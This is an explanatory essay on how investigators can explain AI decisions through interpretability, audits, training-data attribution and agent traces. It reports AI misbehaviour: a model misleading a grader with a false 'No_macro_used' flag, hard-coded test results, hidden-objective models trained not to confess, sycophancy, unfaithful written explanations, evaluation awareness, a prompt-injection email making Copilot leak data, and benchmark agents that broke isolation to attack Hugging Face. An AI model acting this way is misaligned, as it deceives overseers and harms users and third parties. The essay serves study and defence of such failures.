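Patching requires some idea of where to look. An attribution graph suggests where by tracing a path from the input to the output. Lindsey and colleagues use a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which works roughly as follows:

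1. Train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using features, patterns that often stand for a recognisable concept. Their replacement had 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run it on one prompt, and add correction terms wherever its numbers differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output, and drop the weak contributions.
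4. Group related features by hand and label them.
5. Change those features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, which might reach the same answer in a different way.

One of their graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and the model has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives one ending in 5. Together the paths produce 95.

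The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph shows no sign of this method, which children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

Researchers found that the model used the same last-digit feature in an academic citation, where it had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. Replacing the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic.

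A model's written account can also agree with the traced computation. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. The traced computation ran through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model then named preeclampsia in its written rationale. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

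The researchers chose these cases because the method worked on them. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Someone investigating a disputed decision can't choose the prompt, so the method may well fail.

An explanation of one model may not apply to another. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module in Llama 3.1 8B. The module works with circular representations of numbers. The two models may add differently, or the two research groups may have looked for different kinds of structure.

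### What to store

A company could save activations along with its ordinary logs, but they take up a lot of space. In a model with 80 layers, one vector of 8,192 numbers per layer at 16 bits (two bytes) per number comes to

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

or about 1.3 megabytes for every token. The token's text takes up about four bytes. If a loan application and the model's answer run to 2,000 tokens, the text needs about 8 kilobytes and the activations 2.6 gigabytes. A bank with 1,000 applications a day would add 2.6 terabytes daily, and this leaves out the numbers computed inside each layer.

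Storing every activation is seldom necessary, because an investigator with a snapshot of the model can recompute them by running the logged prompt and answer through it again. The recomputed activations should match the originals except for small rounding differences.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call recovering activations from a chip's memory after an incident "largely aspirational" with current tools. A company that kept the weights and the full prompt can avoid much of this problem by recomputing the activations. But the recomputed activations can mislead if a hardware or software fault caused the original answer, because a system without the fault would produce normal activations.

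Probe scores take much less storage. Ten probes that each save a two-byte score would add 20 bytes per token, or 40 kilobytes for the 2,000-token case. The company has to choose the properties in advance, so it would learn nothing from the scores about a property that nobody thought to measure. The scores could still help it decide which cases to re-run in full.

A 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) from Anthropic has a section on large-scale monitoring of activations in transcripts from reinforcement learning. This monitoring covers training, but the same kind of calculation could run alongside a live service and write its scores to the log.

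### Content that the text leaves out

Because written reasons can omit real influences, researchers have begun to read activations during safety tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of English. One language model writes a description of the vector h, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the average value of

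‖h − rebuilt h‖²

which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. A description that leaves out something important makes the second model's task harder, so the first model learns to include it. In the finished versions, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Anthropic used the tool to test its own models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true in its script. According to the descriptions of its activations, the variable was a trick to mislead whoever would grade the task. The model's written output mentioned neither a grader nor any intent to mislead. A log would have shown the macro and the false statement, but not whether the statement was a simple mistake.

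Activations can also support a more innocent explanation than the log suggests. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like concealment in the log. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported the finding that it had calculated the answer early. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

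The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On seven of those ten, no response mentioned an evaluation in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

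Nobody can check directly whether a model "believes" it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic and rose when they strengthened the activation pattern associated with being tested. On a test about blackmail, however, the measure showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens missed the relevant passage.

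The descriptions are also generated text, and they often contain false claims. For example, one included the false claim that a passage on Korean history referred to a particular historical source. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across several tokens. Researchers can check claims about the input against the input, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. Descriptions are therefore most useful as hypotheses to test by other methods.

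In one such follow-up, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the activations at one token, converted that edit into a change to the activations, and applied it. The model gave odd numbers more often, which suggests that the reward in the original descriptions had influenced its answers.

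A second Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, uses a different method. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later in the text, and average the results over 1,000 prompts. Applying these averages to a single activation gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them.

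In safety tests, these lists included "leverage" and "panic" when the written output showed no sign of either. They sometimes also included "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had detected that the scenario was artificial. Removing the corresponding patterns could cause malicious behaviour that was otherwise absent. A log of good behaviour in a test may therefore be a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere.

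The method only finds concepts that correspond to single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers its results are mostly unreadable. According to Anthropic, the patterns it detects play no part in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts and using correct grammar. A postcode may therefore have affected a loan decision even if "postcode" never appears in the lists for that decision.

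### Does access to internals help auditors?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a backdoor that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't examine a system's parts separately, for instance to find out whether the model or an output filter blocked an answer. A developer that knows the tests could adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

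With white-box access, auditors can study activations, fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, and use gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the computation would affect the output. Casper and colleagues class training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as white-box. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on a company's model but can't copy its weights, which would answer one of the main commercial objections to white-box audits.

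Their argument is mostly about what each kind of access makes possible. Results so far are mixed on whether auditors actually find more with access to internal states.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams with different levels of access tried to discover the hidden objective, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this audit depended crucially on access to the training data, so the experiment is weak evidence for the value of activations on their own.

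Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents instead of people. Agents that could only talk to the model and read descriptions of its activations found the hidden objective without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into features, didn't reliably help. Agents that could search the early training data had an easier route, because a search for "reward model" almost immediately found the documents the researchers had planted.

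This is encouraging for activation reading, but the researchers were testing their own tool. They had also changed the grading rules. They had reasons for the change and checked the grader against their own judgements, but the new rules gave more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which is the kind their tool produces.

In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

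| Tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

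The three best tools all used black-box access. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but they did slightly worse than conversation alone on models trained more strongly against confessing. No tool helped much with the hardest group.

Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same evidence.

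These results suggest that white-box tools are not always better, but they don't show that a log is enough, because every tool tested needed a running model. The black-box tools also included ways of prompting that a company might not offer its customers. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests.

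The task also differs from investigating an incident. The agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas someone investigating a refused loan already knows what the model did and wants to know why. An agent could succeed by naming a model's bias without learning anything about how it worked.

### Several explanations for one network

Even full access to a network may not lead to a single explanation of it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A bank might use XOR to flag an application when its own records and a credit agency's disagree about whether the applicant has debts.

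The network could compute this in several ways. It could check whether at least one record shows a debt and whether both do, and flag the application if only the first is true. Or it could check whether only the bank's record shows a debt and whether only the agency's does, and flag the application if either is true. Both methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so replay can't distinguish them.

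A network's activations can fit more than one explanation of its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues first searched a network for circuits, parts that still give every correct answer without the rest of the network. They found 85, and each had an average of 535.8 different interpretations consistent with its activations. They then started with two possible methods and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. They counted a match as perfect if changing a step in the method always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations. Even this strict form of patching gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each method.

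The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the networks' middle layers increased from two to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Another reply is to set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

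The problem may also be smaller in large language models, which learn many tasks and differ greatly from a network with a handful of neurons. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility but think anyone who believes it should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

The first reply seems adequate for some claims about a single decision. Replacing h₂ in the bank's small network raised the applicant's score from 0.54 to 0.61, and this result holds whatever we call h₂. Calling h₂ "trouble managing debt" is an interpretation, and another expert might say it measures total monthly repayments. To decide between the two interpretations, the investigator could look for an applicant with high repayments and no sign of trouble managing debt, and check whether h₂ is high.

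## Can a behaviour be traced back to training?

Replacing h₂ in the bank's small network shows how that number affects an applicant's score, but not why the network learned to compute it. That depends on training, which ends before an operating log begins. If version 3.2 lowers the scores of nearly everyone who is new in a job, the log can reveal this pattern and replay can confirm it, but neither shows how training produced it.

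For that, the investigator needs the supplier's training records, which help in different ways:

| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Datasets and their versions | Look for unusual examples and retrain without them |
| Order of the examples, and random seeds | Repeat the original training run instead of a merely similar one |
| Reward signals and their weights | Work out which answers the training favoured |
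| Change log | List the differences between two versions |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Find out when the behaviour appeared |

Reward signals are scores that guide reinforcement learning. Replaying a model requires its deployed weights, but keeping those weights can't replace keeping training records such as reward signals, because many different training histories could have led to the same behaviour.

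### Attributing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if its developer removed a training example or gave it more or less weight. The most direct test is to retrain the model. Suppose the training data include 300 loans to new employees who lost their jobs in one bad year, and the supplier retrains the model without them, keeping everything else the same. If the refused applicant's score rises from 0.54 to 0.61, including those loans had lowered it by 0.07.

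Retraining a small credit model takes little computation, but retraining a language model for every suspicious document in its training data would take far too much. Researchers therefore try to estimate the result without retraining.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method called TracIn. It uses the loss, a number that measures the model's error on a case. In the ideal version, TracIn measures how much the loss on the applicant's case falls or rises each time the training program uses a particular past loan. The net fall over all those uses is that loan's influence. If the program uses one example at a time, the influences of all the examples add up exactly to the overall fall in loss.

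The ideal version requires knowing about the applicant while training is still going on. The practical version uses saved checkpoints instead:

influence of z on z′ = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(wᵢ, z′)

Here z is the past loan, z′ is the applicant's case, wᵢ is the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. The dot product multiplies the gradients for z and z′ entry by entry and adds up the products. It is positive if a small training step that reduces the loss on the past loan would also reduce the loss on the applicant's case, and negative if the step would increase it.

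With two weights and two checkpoints, the calculation might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Gradient for past loan | Gradient for applicant | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.1 | (2, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3 |
| Second | 0.1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | 0.1 × (−1 + 0) = −0.1 |

The influence is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Nobody knows whether the refused applicant would have repaid, so the investigator has to choose an outcome to measure the loss against. If she chooses "won't repay", a positive influence means the past loan, on balance, pushed the model towards predicting a default.

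Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of the images in a training set wrong labels and ranking every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with less than 50% for two older methods. This is good evidence that TracIn can find odd examples, but the test didn't check whether removing an example changes a particular output as predicted. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the model learned these classes at different times. A supplier that keeps only the last checkpoint would lose this information.

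The checkpoint version also ignores the order in which the original run used the examples. Garima and colleagues see this as an improvement in one sense, because the order changes from run to run. It is a drawback for someone investigating one past model, since the order in that run may have mattered. The formula gives a score even to a loan that was never in the training data, so the investigator still needs the dataset to show that the model learned from a particular loan.

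Influence functions address the retraining question more directly. They calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of one training example, then extend this to removing the example completely. Garima and colleagues point out a weakness when a dataset contains copies. If the same loan appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, although the two together matter a great deal, as in the problem of the two riflemen. TracIn would credit both copies.

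OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for text that matches a model's output. It looks for long word-for-word matches and ranks the documents that contain them, according to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026). In that paper's tests on program code with renamed variables, the tool did poorly on passages longer than 15 tokens because each new name interrupted the match.

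A match is evidence of what the training data contains, but it does not establish that the matching text caused the output. If the bank's language model writes that "frequent job changes suggest unstable income", OLMoTrace might find a web page with those words. But the model might have learned the idea from hundreds of other pages and written the same sentence without that one. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes similar wording from causal influence.

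### How well the estimates predict retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain a model without each one, and compare the actual changes in loss with those the method predicted. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the actual and predicted changes. It is 1 if the method ranks the retrained models perfectly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

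The best recent results come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Other methods approximate the influence function for large networks, while MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

| Test of MAGIC | Data removed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
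| Small image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.96 |
| Small image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | 0.91 |
| Small image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | 5% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 2 billion weights (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning a language model with 92 million weights (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | Above 0.99 |

Existing methods scored about 0.25 on the image classifier in Ilyas and Engstrom's test and no better than random guessing on the larger language model. MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data are removed, because it assumes that the effects of small changes add up linearly.

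The tests so far have been modest in scale. Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues used just 2,048 training examples. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which developed the underlying calculation, used models with at most 2 billion weights. To explain each output, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. When Chen and colleagues used 50 backward calculations to cover 500 outputs, their best score fell to 0.34 for the image classifier and 0.39 for the language model.

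MAGIC's high scores also depend on keeping the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice the same when retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed these choices because they wanted to explain one particular model, not the average result of a training method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) found that, for a typical image, retraining a classifier on the same data with new random choices caused 3.4 times as much variance in the output as switching to a different subset of the data. In two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. If the supplier of an image classifier didn't save the random seeds, a retrained model may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the removed examples.

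Removing data at random is probably an easier test than removing a coherent group, such as all the loans from the bad year, which is what an investigator would want to do. The effects of the examples in such a group may depend on each other. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data, where a behaviour appears only if training includes at least one of the first two groups and at least one of the last two. Adding up a separate score for each group can't represent this. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, according to recent studies, influence estimates for large language models can correspond only weakly to what happens when someone actually changes the data.

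Attribution can still provide good leads if someone tests them by retraining. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in the open language model OLMo 2 to its preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled. Filtering out the suspect pairs and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so this test is closer to a real investigation than most. It was possible because OLMo 2's developer had released the data and checkpoints. According to the paper, similar tests on other models will have to wait until their developers do the same.

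### Dating a change with checkpoints

An investigator who doesn't suspect any particular data can start by finding out when the behaviour appeared. She runs the same test, such as scoring 500 applications from people with short employment, on successive checkpoints and looks for the point where the scores drop. If the scores drop once and stay low, she can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 64 checkpoints, this takes about six tests.

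If the drop occurs between checkpoints 40 and 41, when the training program first used the loans from the bad year, those loans may be the cause, but the learning rate may also have changed then. To separate the two, the supplier could return to checkpoint 40 and continue training twice, once with those loans and once without. This takes less computation than retraining from the start. It works less well if the behaviour grew gradually, because no short interval would contain the whole change.

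Comparing released versions can also help trace a behaviour to training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. Mentions of goblins rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of other responses. OpenAI found that a reward signal used to train this personality favoured metaphors about such creatures, and that a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes.

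OpenAI could see from records of the models' outputs when their habit of mentioning goblins grew and where it was concentrated, but it needed its training records to find the reward signal. GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI discovered the cause, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. This fits OpenAI's explanation that the habit had spread through training.

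### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had more trouble explaining an earlier change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The problem was clear by 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting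 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. Someone with the answers, separate rewards and weights from the real training run could do the same calculation, but OpenAI's account doesn't include these figures.

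OpenAI ran the training and had access to whatever records existed, but its conclusion was tentative. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite the episode in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* as a case where the cause wasn't obvious even to the developer. OpenAI published this account only a week after the rollback became necessary, so it may have learned more since.

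OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, which also weakens the claim that each change looked beneficial. One change could have caused most of the problem without anyone noticing. If OpenAI kept the models from its separate trials, it could now test them for sycophancy. Testing checkpoints from the combined run could also show whether sycophancy rose steadily or jumped at a particular stage.

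Separating the effects of the changes requires more training runs. With three changes there are eight possible combinations. The results might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Changes included | Sycophantic answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| User ratings | 13% |
| Memory | 11% |
| Fresher data | 11% |
| User ratings and memory | 15% |
| User ratings and fresher data | 28% |
| Memory and fresher data | 12% |
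| All three | 30% |

The three changes together add 20 percentage points, although their separate effects add up to only 5. Most of the increase comes from combining user ratings with fresher data, and removing either from the full update would largely solve the problem.

These runs could all start from the same base model, since OpenAI's updates of this kind involve only the later stages of training. Each combination would need several runs with different seeds, because the differences could be due to chance. With ten changes, a developer would have too many combinations to test, so it might train one model with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out a different one. That would identify any change the sycophancy depended on, but it could miss two changes that were each enough to cause it.

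## How far do an AI agent's records explain its failures?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. The bank's log entry for its scoring model had five fields, whereas an agent can leave a record of thousands of steps. This record, called a trace or transcript, may include every prompt, every tool call and its result, and the reasoning the model wrote before each action. If any operating log can explain a system's behaviour on its own, it is probably this kind.

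Suppose the bank now uses an agent that looks up credit files for itself. It refuses an applicant who has never paid late, and leaves this trace:

| Step | Agent's action | Recorded result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the application | Name, date of birth, income and debts |
| 2 | Searched a credit agency's files by name | Two late payments, under the same name but a different date of birth |
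| 3 | Summarised the file | "Two late payments in two years" |
| 4 | Recommended a decision | Refuse |

Comparing the first two results shows that the agent used another person's credit file, but the trace doesn't show why nothing stopped it. The model may have overlooked the date of birth, or the program that passes search results to the model may have cut the date off before the model received it.

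### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for distinguishing such possibilities. They adapt it from aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an airline's organisation down to a pilot's mistake. For AI agents, the chain consists of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt.

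Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent and concern its task, its tools or the information it receives. A customer-service agent might usually give good advice because it can look up past orders, but give generic advice whenever the order system limits the number of requests.

Cognitive errors are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues imagine an agent adding payments to a website. It could overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or forget to handle errors. The researchers use "cognitive" for flaws that people can observe in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a human.

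The cognitive error comes last in the chain, and the other two kinds of factor help bring it about. The categories can overlap, so Ezell and colleagues suggest putting each factor wherever it best helps people find a remedy. The framework supplies hypotheses, which investigators then need records to test:

| Record | Factors it helps identify |
| --- | --- |
| System prompt, scaffolding logs, change logs | System |
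| User's prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Tool versions, permissions, errors and state | Contextual |
| Model's reasoning, answers and actions, with times and identifiers | All three |
| Exact version, settings and seeds, and access to the model | All three, mainly by letting investigators reconstruct the incident |

In the bank's case, the scaffolding log should show whether the date of birth reached the model. If it did, the model made an observation error. If it didn't, the fault was in the scaffolding, and a better model would have made the same mistake.

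Even a full activity log can omit the state of a tool. Ezell and colleagues describe a web-browsing agent that logs screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. The paper recommends that developers record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after each interaction. This state is short-lived, so it has to be saved at the time.

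Ordinary logs can also be deleted quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. It stored nothing for some customers, under agreements with them. The paper suggests keeping complete logs for a default period, extending that period when someone needs to investigate, and setting a longer one from the start for agents with riskier tasks, such as making purchases.

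### EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

Public information was enough to suggest a factor of each kind. The scaffolding neither filtered out the malicious email nor blocked the harmful output. The attacker could place text in an inbox that Copilot read. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and followed them anyway.

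Microsoft's public advisories don't show whether the model could tell whose instructions it was reading. Clearer labels on outside text might help if it couldn't, but might achieve little if it could and still obeyed. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after the fix. The reasoning might not be conclusive, since it can leave out what influenced the model. But an investigator with access to the old system could add the labels and see whether the attack still worked.

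Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain any of this material, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues cite an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. A database could put both in the same category because the injuries were similar.

### Reading a trace and re-running it

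One way to look for the step that caused an agent to fail is to give the trace to a person or another language model and ask where the agent went wrong. This works on any saved trace, even if nobody can run the agent any more. However, two careful readers of the bank's trace could disagree, because one might blame the search by name in step 2 and the other the careless summary in step 3.

The other way is to return the agent to an earlier point, correct the suspected step and let it continue. Suppose an investigator does this 20 times for each correction, with these invented results:

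| Correction | Refusals in 20 runs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 19 |
| Step 1: same application in a clearer layout | 18 |
| Step 2: applicant's own credit file, with no late payments | 3 |
| Step 3: summary notes that the dates of birth don't match | 4 |

The layout of the application made little or no difference, but the other person's credit file clearly mattered. Correcting either step 2 or step 3 prevents most refusals, so the experiment doesn't identify a single faulty step. One could choose the earliest step whose correction prevents the failure, which would be step 2, but that is a convention, and the bank might still find it easier to fix step 3.

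A correction can also stop a failure without revealing its cause. If the investigator inserted "approve this application" before step 4, the refusals would stop, but this wouldn't show that a missing instruction had caused them. The correction should therefore change as little as possible besides the suspected fault.

Re-running an agent requires everything needed to replay a single answer, and usually a simulated copy of the agent's surroundings as well. A group of agents that communicate is harder to re-run. If an investigator changes one agent's message, the others may reply differently, and the log contains only their replies to the original message. The investigator would have to re-run the whole group, which might then behave quite differently for reasons unrelated to the change.

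### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit specified weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which included the agents' raw chains of thought. It also gave them 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of which were fragments of files.

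On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain about 30% of the relevant activity. The missing transcripts also led to misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, with the larger set of transcripts, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others.

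To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find who had written each one:

| Result | Messages |
| --- | --- |
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the probable agent, but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite justify the first figure, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The check covered only what agents wrote on this board. The investigators found that agents had also communicated elsewhere, although their scans suggested that this was a small minority of the total.

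### What happened, and when

The sequence of events is the best-supported part of their account. Agents set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. On 11 July, most activity shifted to Hugging Face, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Messages and transcripts often record the same event independently, and Hugging Face's own account supports the date the attack ended.

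The order of individual actions is less certain. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for the steps in between. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. So the investigators looked for points where an agent had seen the time, for example by checking the date on its computer, and spread the other steps evenly between those points. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:20 ten steps later, they assumed each step took two minutes.

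They tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were off by at most a few minutes.

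The reconstructed times are accurate enough to follow an attack over several days, but not always to establish who did something first. The investigators found three agents that seemed to have discovered a technique before the agent whose version spread across the board, but they could not rule out errors in those times.

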